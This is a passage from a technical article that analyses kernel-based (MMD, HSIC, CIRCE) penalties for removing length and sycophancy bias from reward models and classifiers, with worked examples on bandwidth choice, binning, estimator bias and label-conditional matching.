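Suppose two short responses score 0 and 1, two long ones score 1 and 2, and the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1. Scores that are 0, 1 and 2 apart have similarities of 1, 0.607 and 0.135. The four short–long pairs have an average similarity of $(0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587$. Within each group, the average is $(1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803$ with self-pairings and 0.607 without them. The biased estimate is $0.803 + 0.803 - 2 \times 0.587 = 0.43$, and the unbiased estimate is $0.607 + 0.607 - 2 \times 0.587 = 0.04$.

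A tenfold difference looks alarming, but it comes from the tiny sample. Each score is perfectly similar to itself, and in a group of two, half of the pairings are self-pairings. When the two groups have $m$ responses each and the same true distribution, the biased estimate averages

$$\frac{2}{m}\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]\big)$$

instead of zero. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a bandwidth of 1, that comes to 0.42 for groups of two, 0.05 for groups of sixteen and 0.008 for groups of a hundred. A biased estimate of 0.43 from two responses per group is therefore about what we should expect when length makes no difference at all.

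The unbiased estimate is right on average but can be negative, even though a squared distance cannot. If each group had two scores, 0 and 1, the unbiased estimate would be −0.39 and the biased estimate would be 0.

The error in the biased estimate depends on the scores, so it changes the gradient in training, which a constant error wouldn't do. The error falls when all the scores move closer together, whatever the length of the responses, so with small groups the biased estimate adds some pressure to pull all the scores together. Google's version of the penalty, discussed below, uses the biased formula. Wang and colleagues define the MMD with expectations and don't say how they estimated it.

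Neither estimate takes much computation. The number of similarities grows with the square of the number of responses, but 256 responses have only about 33,000 pairs, and calculating their similarities is trivial compared with running a language model on 256 texts.

### What the bandwidth decides

The table gives the true squared MMD between the scores of short and long responses in two cases. In the first, every short response scores 1 and every long one scores 2. In the second, every short response scores 1 and the long ones are split evenly between 0 and 2, so the averages match. The last column gives the slope of the penalty in the first case, which is how fast the penalty falls as the gap of 1 begins to close.

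| Bandwidth | Averages differ by 1 | Same average, different spread | Slope in the first case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | about $4 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.00007 | 0.02 |

At a bandwidth of 10, the penalty for the difference in averages is more than 100 times the penalty for the difference in spread. The reason is that a wide Gaussian bump is almost a parabola near its peak, so $k(s,t) \approx 1 - (s-t)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If we put this into the formula for the squared MMD, the variances of the two groups cancel, which leaves

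$$\text{MMD}^2 \approx \left(\frac{\text{difference in means}}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

With a wide kernel, the penalty mostly measures the difference between average scores. The kernel is still characteristic, so the penalty is zero only when the distributions are identical, but other differences contribute little to it. Penalizing the correlation between score and group has a similar effect, because with two groups the correlation is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

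*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) demonstrates the effect with a statistical test on two pairs of two-dimensional normal distributions. The means were 0.2 apart in both pairs, but the variance was 0.30 in one and 0.10 in the other, so the narrower pair overlapped less. The test had to detect that the narrower pair was further apart. The median heuristic, a common rule of thumb, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between data points. The MMD test detected the difference in 90% of trials at 0.3 times that value, 33% at the median, and 4% at twice the median, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% error rate. The approximation predicts this decline because the difference in means was the same in both pairs.

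*Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness in features that neural networks extract from music and other audio. With the median bandwidth, the test detected a shift in the mean in all 20 draws, but it detected a rotation chosen to be comparable in only 0 to 4 of 20, depending on the network. But the median bandwidth is less extreme for a reward, which is a single number, than for these high-dimensional features.

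A bandwidth that is too small makes the penalty nearly flat when scores are far apart. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the penalty for a gap of 1 is almost at its maximum of 2, but its slope is practically zero, so gradient descent gets almost no signal to close the gap. *Improve SGD Training via Aligning Mini-batches* (2020) notes that the Gaussian kernel has a small gradient both for points that are very close and for points that are far apart.

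The best bandwidth therefore changes during training. If all short responses share one score and all long responses share another, the slope is steepest when the bandwidth is about 0.7 times the gap, so the kernel should narrow as the gap closes. *Deep MMD Gradient Flow without adversarial training* (2024) proves a similar result for normal distributions and uses it to argue for adapting the kernel as the distributions approach each other.

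Researchers who train with an MMD loss have tried several ways to handle the choice of kernel bandwidth. *Improve SGD Training via Aligning Mini-batches* keeps a running median of the distances and sums several Gaussian kernels of different bandwidths, so that at least one has a useful slope. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015), which trained networks to generate data by minimizing an MMD, also used a sum of kernels and called the best choice of bandwidth an open problem. *Fair Representation* (2021) prefers the rational quadratic kernel, which is equivalent to mixing infinitely many Gaussians and is less sensitive to the bandwidth. *Adaptive generative moment matching networks for improved learning of dependence structures* (2025) proposed updating the bandwidths each time the training loss levels off.

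### Bandwidths in practice

The most relevant advice comes from work on MinDiff, Google's method for making classifiers fairer. In *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) penalized the MMD between a classifier's predicted probabilities for two groups, using only examples whose true label was negative. They tested the method on census records of about 40,000 people, predicting who earned more than \$50,000, with men and women as the two groups.

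They varied the kernel width and got the best compromise between accuracy and fairness with widths from about 0.1 to 0.5. These widths were close to the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities, and they conjectured that setting the width near the standard deviation would also work for other distributions. Much smaller widths reduced accuracy. (Their kernel leaves out the 2 in the denominator, so a width of 0.1 in their formula equals a bandwidth of 0.07 in the one above.) The choice between Gaussian and Laplace kernels made little difference.

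Google later added the method to TensorFlow. The kernel in *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.GaussianKernel* has a default width of 0.1, and the documentation recommends the standard deviation of the predictions as a first guess. Using the default without checking it against the standard deviation would be a mistake for reward models, because rewards have no fixed range, unlike probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. If the rewards had a standard deviation of 3, a width of 0.1 would give almost every pair of responses a similarity of zero. The TensorFlow loss can also transform the predictions before comparing them, for example to limit their range.

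Prost and colleagues also compared the MMD penalty with a correlation penalty. Without either, the classifier was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rate differed between the sexes by 0.12. The MMD penalty could reduce that difference to below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83%. The correlation penalty never got it below 0.02, and at its strongest it cut accuracy to about 65%. They suggest that correlation matches only the mean and variance, although strictly it matches only the mean. The result is some evidence that matching more of the distribution helps, at least when the goal is to equalize false positive rates, which depend on how many scores pass a threshold rather than on the average score.

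Veitch and colleagues used a much wider kernel in their text experiments, a Gaussian with a bandwidth of 10 applied to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.7 and that of 0.01 is −4.6, so a classifier's log-probabilities lie well within 10 of each other unless it is extremely confident. Their penalty must then have been close to the squared difference in mean log-probability, divided by 100. The theory behind the method concerns whole distributions, but its first experiments probably tested something closer to matching averages. Such a kernel also produces small values, which may explain why they tried penalty weights as high as 128.

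Wang and colleagues mention Gaussian kernels as an example but give no bandwidth. Their paper doesn't link to code for the method either; its only repository link is to another project's fine-tuning script. Without the bandwidth, readers can't tell whether the reward models matched whole distributions or mainly averages, and anyone reproducing the results has to choose their own value.

### The full loss and one step of training

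Wang and colleagues sort the responses into $M$ bins by their value of $Z$, for example by length. With $P_m(r)$ for the distribution of scores in bin $m$, the reward model trains to minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda \sum_{m,m' \in [M]} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary preference loss. The second sums the differences between all pairs of bins, and as written counts each pair twice. "MMD" here means the squared quantity, as Wang and colleagues define it.

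In each training step, the reward model scores every response in a batch of preference pairs. The score difference within each pair determines the preference loss, and the scores grouped by bin determine the penalty. The training software then backpropagates the gradient of the total loss through the scores to the network's weights.

The four responses from the earlier example can be arranged as two preference pairs to show how the two terms interact. For prompt A, the short response scores 0 and the long one 1, and the labeller chose the long one. For prompt B, the short response scores 1 and the long one 2, but the labeller chose the short one. The table shows how much each term pushes each score, using the biased estimate with a bandwidth of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, and counting the two length groups as one pair. A positive number raises the score.

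| Response | Score | Preference loss | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, short, rejected | 0 | −0.13 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| A, long, chosen | 1 | +0.13 | −0.61 | −0.47 |
| B, short, chosen | 1 | +0.37 | +0.61 | +0.97 |
| B, long, rejected | 2 | −0.37 | −0.14 | −0.50 |

For prompt B the terms agree, because the reward model overrated the long response. For prompt A they conflict, and the penalty lowers the score of a response that the labeller, rightly or wrongly, preferred. The penalty raises the scores of short responses and lowers those of long ones until the distributions match, regardless of the responses' quality.

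However, training can't move the four scores independently, because the same weights produce all of them. Reducing the influence of length would move all four roughly as the penalty pushes them, which is how the penalty is supposed to remove the bias. But training may change the weights in some other way if that would match the distributions equally well.

The effect of a penalty weight $\lambda$ depends on the bandwidth. The crude reward model from the 100 preference pairs gives every long response a bonus of $w$, which settles at 0.85 without a penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonus shrinks to 0.09 at a bandwidth of 1, but only to 0.77 at a bandwidth of 10. At the larger bandwidth, shrinking it to 0.09 requires $\lambda = 100$. Wang and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 100 in their length experiments, but comparing them with weights from other work requires knowing the bandwidths too.

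With a bandwidth of 0.1, the outcome depends on where training starts. A crude model that starts with no bonus stays near zero, while one that starts with a bonus of 0.85 stays there because the penalty is flat at that distance. This could matter for a real reward model, which starts from a language model that may already have a length bias.

A squared penalty also never reduces the bonus to exactly zero, because its slope shrinks to zero as the gap closes. For this reason, *Generative Moment Matching Networks* minimized the square root of the estimate instead and reported better results. In the crude example with a bandwidth of 1, a square-root penalty would eliminate the bonus at any $\lambda$ above 0.2. It is less clear whether that would improve a reward model, since some of the association with length may be legitimate.

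In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) also found that MinDiff made small image classifiers fairer but had almost no effect on networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly. These large networks give nearly the same prediction for every positive training example, whatever the group, so the penalty is already close to zero, even though the networks still make more errors for one group on new images. Stopping training early helped, as did flooding, which keeps the main loss from falling below a set level.

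Reward models are very large networks, but this failure probably does not occur in them in the same form. A perfect fit to preference pairs determines only which response scores higher for each prompt, so the scores can still differ systematically with length. Veldanda and colleagues note that penalties for demographic parity, which compare predictions over all examples regardless of label, do not have the problem. They also found that results for the smaller networks, where MinDiff worked, depended heavily on batch size, which does seem relevant to reward models.

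### Matching scores or matching representations

Wang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about what the penalty compares. When it introduces the regularizer, it applies the MMD to $f(T)$, the "latent representation" of the prompt and response together ($T$). That would be the vector of internal features from which the last layer computes the score. A few lines later, the full loss applies the MMD to the score $r(x,y)$ instead. An appendix on demographic bias applies it to the representation again.

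Matching the distribution of the whole vector across lengths is the stronger condition, because it also matches the distribution of anything computed from the vector, including the score. If only the score distributions match, the vector may still encode length exactly. This can be an advantage, because the reward model can then use length to judge whether a response is too short for a request for a full proof, provided that the overall score distributions are equal.

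Matching the distribution of the feature vector across lengths would catch some dependence on length that matching the distribution of scores misses. The reward model that scores long responses higher for half of the prompts and short ones higher for the other half has the same score distribution at both lengths. But if its internal features also encode the kind of prompt, a high score always occurs with the first kind among long responses and with the second kind among short ones. The joint distribution of the features then differs by length, and the penalty applies. If the vector contained no information about the prompt beyond the score, this version would miss the dependence too.

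The stronger condition can reduce accuracy. *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) used the MMD to match representations across groups in census data and found that the main predictions became less accurate as the group became harder to recover from the representation. For length, the features that must be removed may include real signs of thoroughness.

Estimation is also harder in many dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) analyses two normal distributions whose means are a fixed distance apart. Even when the bandwidth grows with the typical distance between points, the squared MMD shrinks roughly as $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and it shrinks faster if the bandwidth is too large. The internal vector of Llama-3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the penalty could be very small compared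 with the noise from a batch of ordinary size.

The score version is the more likely reading, because the full loss is the most explicit statement of what the reward model minimizes. The causal argument also supports this version most directly, since Veitch and colleagues' theorem concerns the prediction, not the features it is computed from.

### A variant for direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It turns the formula for the optimal policy around, so that the policy determines the reward:

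$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a prompt offset}.$$

The offset cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can replace the score in the preference loss with the logarithm of the probability ratio and use the policy itself as the reward model.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues propose a version of their penalty for DPO, but they report no experiments with it. The preference loss uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio as usual, while the penalty compares the distributions of the plain ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ across bins.

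Matching the distributions of ratios is equivalent to matching those of log-ratios if the match is exact, but the choice makes a large difference to a penalty with a finite bandwidth. Log-ratios of −8 and −4 correspond to ratios of 0.0003 and 0.018, and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 gives these a similarity close to 1. Log-ratios of 4 and 4.1 correspond to ratios of about 55 and 60, whose similarity under the same kernel is close to 0. A penalty on the ratios would be insensitive to large differences in log-ratio among responses that the policy has made less likely, and very sensitive to small ones among responses it has made much more likely. Matching the log-ratios would avoid this and would be closer to the reward-model version, since the log-ratio corresponds to the score.

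Length causes another problem with either form. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so its spread tends to grow with the number of tokens. If each token's log-ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total would have a standard deviation of 1 for a 100-token response and 2 for a 400-token response. The penalty would then apply even if the policy favoured neither length on average, and training could reduce it by changing token probabilities less in long responses than in short ones.

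## Dividing length and other features into bins

The MMD compares two groups of scores, so it applies directly when $Z$ is binary, such as whether a response opens with a flattering phrase. Length has hundreds of values, and few responses in a training batch have the same number of tokens.

Sorting responses into $M$ bins lets each group contain several scores, which is necessary because one or two are not enough to estimate a distribution. Wang and colleagues say they use bins to reduce computation, but that is a weaker reason, since the similarities take little computation however we group the scores.

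The length experiments tested 10, 20 and 30 bins, each with five penalty weights. The demographic bias experiments used 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. The paper describes this grouping as a way to stabilize training. It does not report the edges of the length bins.

### More bins make a stronger penalty

$M$ bins form $M(M-1)/2$ distinct pairs, or 45 pairs for 10 bins, 190 for 20, 435 for 30 and 1,770 for 60. Because the penalty is a sum over these pairs, not an average, the same $\lambda$ gives a different penalty strength at each $M$.

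Suppose the lengths are spread evenly over the bins and the average score rises steadily with length, by 1 in total from the shortest responses to the longest. With a wide kernel, the squared MMD between two bins is roughly the squared difference between their average scores, divided by $\sigma^2$. Adding this up over all distinct pairs gives

$$\frac{M^2-1}{12\,\sigma^2},$$

or $8.3/\sigma^2$ for 10 bins, $33/\sigma^2$ for 20 and $75/\sigma^2$ for 30. The length bias is identical in the three cases, but $\lambda = 1$ with 30 bins is about as strong as $\lambda = 9$ with 10. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs almost removes the difference, leaving $0.18/\sigma^2$ for 10 bins and $0.17/\sigma^2$ for 30.

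Unless Wang and colleagues averaged in their code, trying three different numbers of bins was largely another way of varying the penalty weight. They plot the resulting models together without separating them by number of bins, so it is unclear whether finer bins helped.

One way around the problem is to choose the weight by how much it reduces predictive performance. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) recommend this for a related penalty in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*. They first train without the penalty, then decide how much performance they are willing to lose, for example 5% of accuracy, and search for the largest weight that stays within that limit. A weight chosen this way adjusts automatically to the number of bins and the bandwidth.

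### How many responses a bin contains

In the length experiments, each batch had 128 preference pairs, or 256 responses, spread over GPUs at 16 pairs each. Normally each GPU computes the loss on its own pairs, and the software then averages the gradients. For the preference loss, this gives the same result as one large batch because the loss never compares responses from different pairs. The MMD penalty does compare them, so if each GPU computes it separately, it uses only 32 responses at a time. Gathering the scores from all GPUs first would let the penalty use all 256, and this adds little communication because each response has only one score. Wang and colleagues don't say which method they used.

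The table gives the average number of responses per bin. Label-conditional matching, which treats chosen and rejected responses separately, halves every figure.

| | 10 bins | 20 bins | 30 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole batch | 25.6 | 12.8 | 8.5 |
| Whole batch, label-conditional | 12.8 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| One GPU | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| One GPU, label-conditional | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For the 60 demographic bins they don't report a batch size. A batch of 256 responses would put about four in each bin.

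Groups this small are a problem for the biased estimate of the MMD. For two bins with $m$ and $n$ responses and the same true distribution of scores, its average is not zero but

$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\Big)\big(k(0)-\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]\big),$$

where $k(0)$ is the similarity of a score to itself, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. Take normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a bandwidth of 1. If the bins fill evenly, the error per pair of bins over the whole batch is 0.03 with 10 bins, 0.07 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. For comparison, a real difference of half a standard deviation between the averages of two bins gives a squared MMD of 0.05. With 30 bins the error is twice that. On a single GPU it is 0.26 even with 10 bins.

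As the number of bins $M$ increases, the total error grows faster than the total penalty for a real bias. Going from 10 bins to 30 multiplies the penalty for the steady length bonus by 9 but the error by 29, because there are more pairs of bins and the estimate for each pair is noisier.

In the extreme case, each bin holds one response, which is close to what a single GPU would have with 30 bins. The biased estimate for two bins with scores $s$ and $t$ is then $2 - 2k(s,t)$. The sum over all pairs of bins treats every pair of responses alike, whatever their lengths, so the penalty only discourages spread in the scores and works against the preference loss.

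The unbiased estimate has no such error on average, but it is still noisy in small bins, and it is undefined for a bin with one response because its formula divides by $m(m-1)$. With either estimate, the obvious precautions are to gather scores across GPUs and use larger batches and fewer bins.

Veitch and colleagues were in a much safer position because they used batches of 1,024 texts and a binary $Z$. In their product review data, each value of $Z$ would have had about 512 texts per batch, and the smallest of the four groups in the conditional version would have had about 150.

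Even with a binary $Z$, groups can be small. In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the batch size was 32 across four GPUs, and the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the rest. Among 32 chosen responses, about 26 would have the phrase and 6 would not, and most of the error comes from the smaller group. If each GPU handled 8 pairs separately, then about one time in six, every chosen response on a given GPU would have the phrase, and there would be no second group to compare.

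### Where to put the edges

Bins can have equal widths, such as 100 tokens, or equal counts of training responses. The choice matters because response lengths are usually skewed, with many fairly short responses and a few very long ones.

Suppose lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 200 tokens. With ten bins of equal width, except that the last covers everything above 900 tokens, a batch of 256 has about 101 responses in the first bin and 3 in the last. The sum over pairs gives both bins the same weight, so for the same difference in distributions, the penalty pushes a response in the last bin about 35 times as hard as one in the first. Some extra weight on very long responses may be useful, since padding makes responses longer, but here it depends on three scores that change from batch to batch.

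Bins with equal counts, about 26 responses each, avoid this. However, the first bin ends at 21 tokens and the last begins at 461, so a policy could pad an answer from 500 tokens to 1,500 without leaving the last bin. The penalty only compares scores between bins, so it does not compare 500-token responses with 1,500-token ones.

Scores could rise with length inside every bin and drop back at each edge, which would give all the bins the same distribution and make the penalty zero. A neural network is unlikely to learn ten such drops at arbitrary edges. A reward model could more plausibly underrate 500-token responses a little and overrate 1,500-token ones, so that the last bin as a whole matches the others.

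Wider bins can hide more dependence on length. If lengths are spread evenly and the score rises steadily with length, $M$ bins capture all but $1/M^2$ of the variance due to length, or 96% with 5 bins, 99% with 10 and 99.9% with 30. For a steady trend, going beyond 10 bins therefore captures almost nothing more and adds a lot of noise. More bins are useful only if the score changes abruptly with length, for instance at a word limit. Bins capture less in the skewed example. In an exponential distribution, the lengths above any cutoff vary as much as the lengths overall, so with ten equal-count bins, variation within the top bin alone makes up 10% of the total variance in length.

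Some bins will also be empty. With 32 responses on one GPU and 30 equal-count bins, about 10 bins would be empty in a typical step and another 11 would have a single response. The program has to skip empty bins rather than enter zero for their similarities. With zeros, the estimate for a pair with one empty bin would reduce to the average similarity among the other bin's scores, and training would lower it by spreading those scores apart. Skipping bins changes the number of pairs from step to step, which is another reason to average over the pairs instead of summing them.

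Finally, binning discards the order of the lengths. Shuffling the bin labels doesn't change the penalty, so a steady rise in score across ten bins gets the same penalty as the same ten averages in scrambled order. Each pair of adjacent bins also has the same weight as the pair made up of the shortest and longest bins. When the score rises steadily across ten bins and the kernel is wide, the nine adjacent pairs contribute about 1% of the true penalty but 20% of the sampling error.

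Demographic groups have no order, but two of the 60 bins may share an age group and a gender and differ only in race. The penalty does not use this similarity. Matching the three attributes separately would need only 19 pairs of groups instead of 1,770, and each group would contain far more responses. However, it could miss a bias against a particular combination, such as older Black women.

### A penalty that uses length directly

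The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between two variables without bins. Imagine a table with the score and length of every response. If we shuffle the length column, we destroy any link between the two, while each column keeps its own distribution. When score and length are independent, the shuffled table looks statistically like the original. The HSIC is the squared MMD between the two. In the notation of Park and Muandet (2020), in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, it is

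$$\text{HSIC}(r,Z) = \big\lVert \mu_{r,Z} - \mu_r \otimes \mu_Z \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_{r,Z}$ is the average kernel bump over the actual pairs of score and length, and $\mu_r \otimes \mu_Z$ is the same average over shuffled pairs. (Park and Muandet leave out the square.) If the combined kernel is characteristic, the HSIC is zero only when score and length are independent. This is the condition $f(X) \perp Z$ itself, with $Z$ left continuous.

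For a batch of $n$ responses, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{Tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between scores, $L$ the similarities between lengths, and $H$ subtracts averages. The cost is as negligible as for the MMD.

The binned penalty is a special case of the HSIC penalty, in which two lengths have a similarity of 1 if they fall in the same bin and 0 otherwise. With equal-count bins, the HSIC then equals the sum of the squared MMDs over distinct pairs of bins, divided by $M^3$. Replacing this kernel with a Gaussian one restores the order of the lengths, which binning discards. Responses of 210 and 220 tokens then count as nearly the same length, even if a bin edge would have separated them, and a response of 900 tokens counts as very different from both.

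The gain from replacing bins with a kernel on length can be large. In a batch of 256 responses where the score rises linearly with length and the correlation is 0.2, with a wide Gaussian kernel for both variables, the real dependence contributes about 10 times as much to the biased HSIC estimate as sampling error does. With ten equal-count bins the ratio falls to 1.1, and with thirty it falls to 0.35. But a linear relationship is the case that suits a wide kernel best. A wide length kernel is much less sensitive to a model that favours medium-length responses over both short and long ones, for the same reason that a wide kernel on the scores mostly compares averages. A narrower length kernel would detect this pattern but would be noisier. The designer therefore still has to choose a scale for length, but no longer has to set sharp bin edges.

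### Conditioning on another continuous variable

Sometimes the right condition is independence given a third variable, as when the label causes the text. If that variable has two values, such as chosen and rejected, we can compute the HSIC separately for each. If it is continuous, such as a quality rating on a fine scale, there may be only one response at each value.

Park and Muandet defined a conditional version for this situation, the HSCIC:

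$$\text{HSCIC}(r, Z \mid S)(s) = \big\lVert \mu_{r,Z \mid S=s} - \mu_{r \mid S=s} \otimes \mu_{Z \mid S=s} \big\rVert.$$

It is the same comparison as before, made at each value $s$ of the third variable $S$. Kernel ridge regression estimates the three averages at each value of $S$ using responses with similar values.

Quinzan and colleagues used the HSCIC as a penalty for counterfactual invariance, and they point out that the MMD penalty of Veitch and colleagues covers only discrete settings. They also prove that making the prediction independent of $Z$ and the other specified variables, given a suitable $S$, guarantees invariance if the causal diagram is known and some strong, untestable assumptions hold. However, their notion of invariance is weaker than the one for reward models, because it requires only the distribution of predictions, not each prediction, to stay the same when $Z$ changes.

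Quinzan and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated data, on images of simple shapes whose horizontal position should not matter, and on census records with age and gender as the protected attributes. In the simulations, where the true counterfactuals are known, predictions varied less with $Z$ as the HSCIC fell, even with 50 attributes at once, but prediction error rose. They warn that the estimate can take a lot of computation and suggest approximating the kernels with random features.

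Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, reduced the cost with a measure called CIRCE. (Veitch and Gretton were among the co-authors.) The idea is to work out beforehand what $S$ predicts about $Z$, and then penalize the model only for following what is left over. Suppose responses with a quality rating of 7 average 250 tokens. A response with that rating and 300 tokens is 50 tokens longer than expected, and its score should not depend on those 50 tokens. CIRCE does this with kernel features of length as well as length itself, so it also detects nonlinear dependence:

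$$\text{CIRCE} = \Big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(r) \otimes \psi(S) \otimes \big(\psi(Z) - \mathbb{E}[\psi(Z) \mid S]\big)\big] \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the kernel features. For a batch of $B$ responses, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\,\text{Tr}\big(K_r\,(K_S \odot \hat K^{c}_Z)\big),$$

where $K_r$ and $K_S$ contain the similarities for $r$ and $S$, $\hat K^{c}_Z$ contains those between the leftover parts of $Z$, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry.

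CIRCE regresses $\psi(Z)$ on $S$ only once, on held-out data, because this regression does not involve the network being trained. The HSCIC requires three regressions, two of which involve the network's output and must be repeated for every batch. A batch is a small sample for a regression, so the HSCIC penalty is noisier as well as slower to compute. The bias of CIRCE's estimate shrinks as $1/B$, where $B$ is the size of the whole batch rather than of a single bin.

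Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with the HSCIC and with the generalized covariance measure (GCM), which uses plain residuals without kernel features. All three worked on simulated data with one-dimensional variables. In the first test, changing $Z$ without a penalty produced a variance of 0.18 in the predictions, and each penalty reduced this to less than 0.00001. The squared prediction error rose from 0.0002 to about 0.2, because the outcome itself depended on $Z$. When the conditioning variable had 20 dimensions, however, the HSCIC failed completely, and the GCM lost more accuracy than CIRCE for the same invariance.

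In the image experiments, two properties were correlated in training but not at test time, and the task was to predict one of them. With simple shapes, the properties were vertical and horizontal position. CIRCE did about as well as the GCM when their relation was linear, and better than both the GCM and the HSCIC when it was not. With photographs of faces, the network predicted camera angle while lighting was the distraction, and CIRCE did only slightly better than the HSCIC. CIRCE's gain was smaller on faces, where batches had 256 images, than on shapes, where they had 1,024. Wang and colleagues' length experiments also used batches of 256 responses.

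Marginal matching on length would not need CIRCE, because plain HSIC is enough. CIRCE might help with label-conditional matching. The label has only two values, chosen and rejected, so the regression reduces to the average length features of the responses with each label. A developer could compute these averages once from the whole training set.

### Use in reward models

No published work appears to have trained a reward model with an HSIC penalty, and the HSCIC and CIRCE experiments did not include reward models. Li and colleagues compared their information-theoretic method with several other corrections for length bias, none of which used a kernel measure of dependence.

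The closest published method is in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). A second model learns to predict the reward from length, and the reward model then trains to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|,$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the reward $r$ and the second model's prediction $\hat r$. The two models take turns, switching every 8 steps, so that the prediction keeps up as the bias changes. This needs no bins, and because the second model can learn a curve, it can detect a preference for medium-length responses that an ordinary correlation with length would miss. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged, so training can't reduce the penalty that way, as it can with the biased MMD estimate in small bins. But the method matches only the average score at each length, so it misses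 differences in spread.

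## Matching all scores or matching within chosen and rejected responses

Every length bin contains responses that annotators chose and responses that they rejected. Marginal matching pools them and requires the scores of all responses to have the same distribution in every bin. Label-conditional matching requires this separately for the chosen responses and the rejected ones. Depending on how the labels were produced, the wrong method can leave part of a bias in place or create a new one in the opposite direction.

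### The two penalties

The marginal penalty is the one introduced earlier, the sum of the MMDs between the score distributions of all pairs of bins. If $P_m^{c}$ and $P_m^{r}$ are the score distributions of the chosen and the rejected responses in bin $m$, the label-conditional penalty is

$$\sum_{m<m'} \Big[\text{MMD}\big(P_m^{c}, P_{m'}^{c}\big) + \text{MMD}\big(P_m^{r}, P_{m'}^{r}\big)\Big].$$

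Wang and colleagues call the two forms "unconditional" and "conditional".

Matching all scores corresponds to demographic parity in fairness, and matching within chosen and rejected responses corresponds to equalized odds. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and a larger share of the women than of the men will repay. An accurate score is then higher for women on average. That violates demographic parity but not necessarily equalized odds, which compares men and women separately among those who will repay and among those who will default.

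The same conflict arises with rewards. Suppose chosen responses average 2 and rejected ones average 0 at every length, so the averages satisfy label-conditional matching. If annotators chose 60% of the long responses and 40% of the short ones, the long responses average 1.2 overall and the short ones 0.8, which violates marginal matching. Both conditions can hold only if the label is unrelated to length or to the average score. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove a version of this for classifiers when the label causes the input.

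Only the marginal form follows from Wang and colleagues' causal diagram. They justify the label-conditional form on practical grounds, arguing that the main concern is usually whether the model can generate the chosen responses. That argument does not clearly support this penalty. During policy training, the reward model scores new responses that nobody has chosen or rejected.

### Experiments on text classifiers

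Veitch and colleagues had already compared the two forms on classifiers built from BERT, a small language model from Google. They trained with each penalty at a range of weights, then edited the test texts and checked whether the predictions changed.

In their simplest experiment, a classifier used the opening words of Amazon clothing and shoe reviews to predict whether the reviewer gave at least four stars. They flipped a coin to choose which of two nonsense endings to add to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then sampled the reviews so that the ending and the rating agreed only 30% of the time, which made the ending a useful clue. Because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text, label-conditional matching is the appropriate penalty under the theorem. With that penalty, swapping the endings flipped as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels. With marginal matching,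 the lowest figure was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties badly reduced accuracy on unedited reviews.

Accuracy falls because 30% of the reviews with one ending are positive, compared with 70% of those with the other, so marginal matching would penalize even a perfect classifier, as in the film example. A classifier that ignores the endings can equalize its predictions across the two groups only by ignoring sentiment as well. If it instead uses the ending to decide which reviews to misclassify, it can call the same share of both groups positive and still be right 80% of the time, but swapping the endings would then flip more than a quarter of its predictions. Marginal matching therefore pushes the classifier either to ignore sentiment or to depend on the ending in a new way, opposite to the correlation in the data.

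Veitch and colleagues found something similar in their next experiment, which used real features. They took a review's sentiment as $Z$, using the star rating as a proxy, and had the classifier predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". The product affects what people write, so the label again causes the text. They tested the classifier by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. Compared with no penalty, label-conditional matching made its predictions more stable and marginal matching made them less stable.

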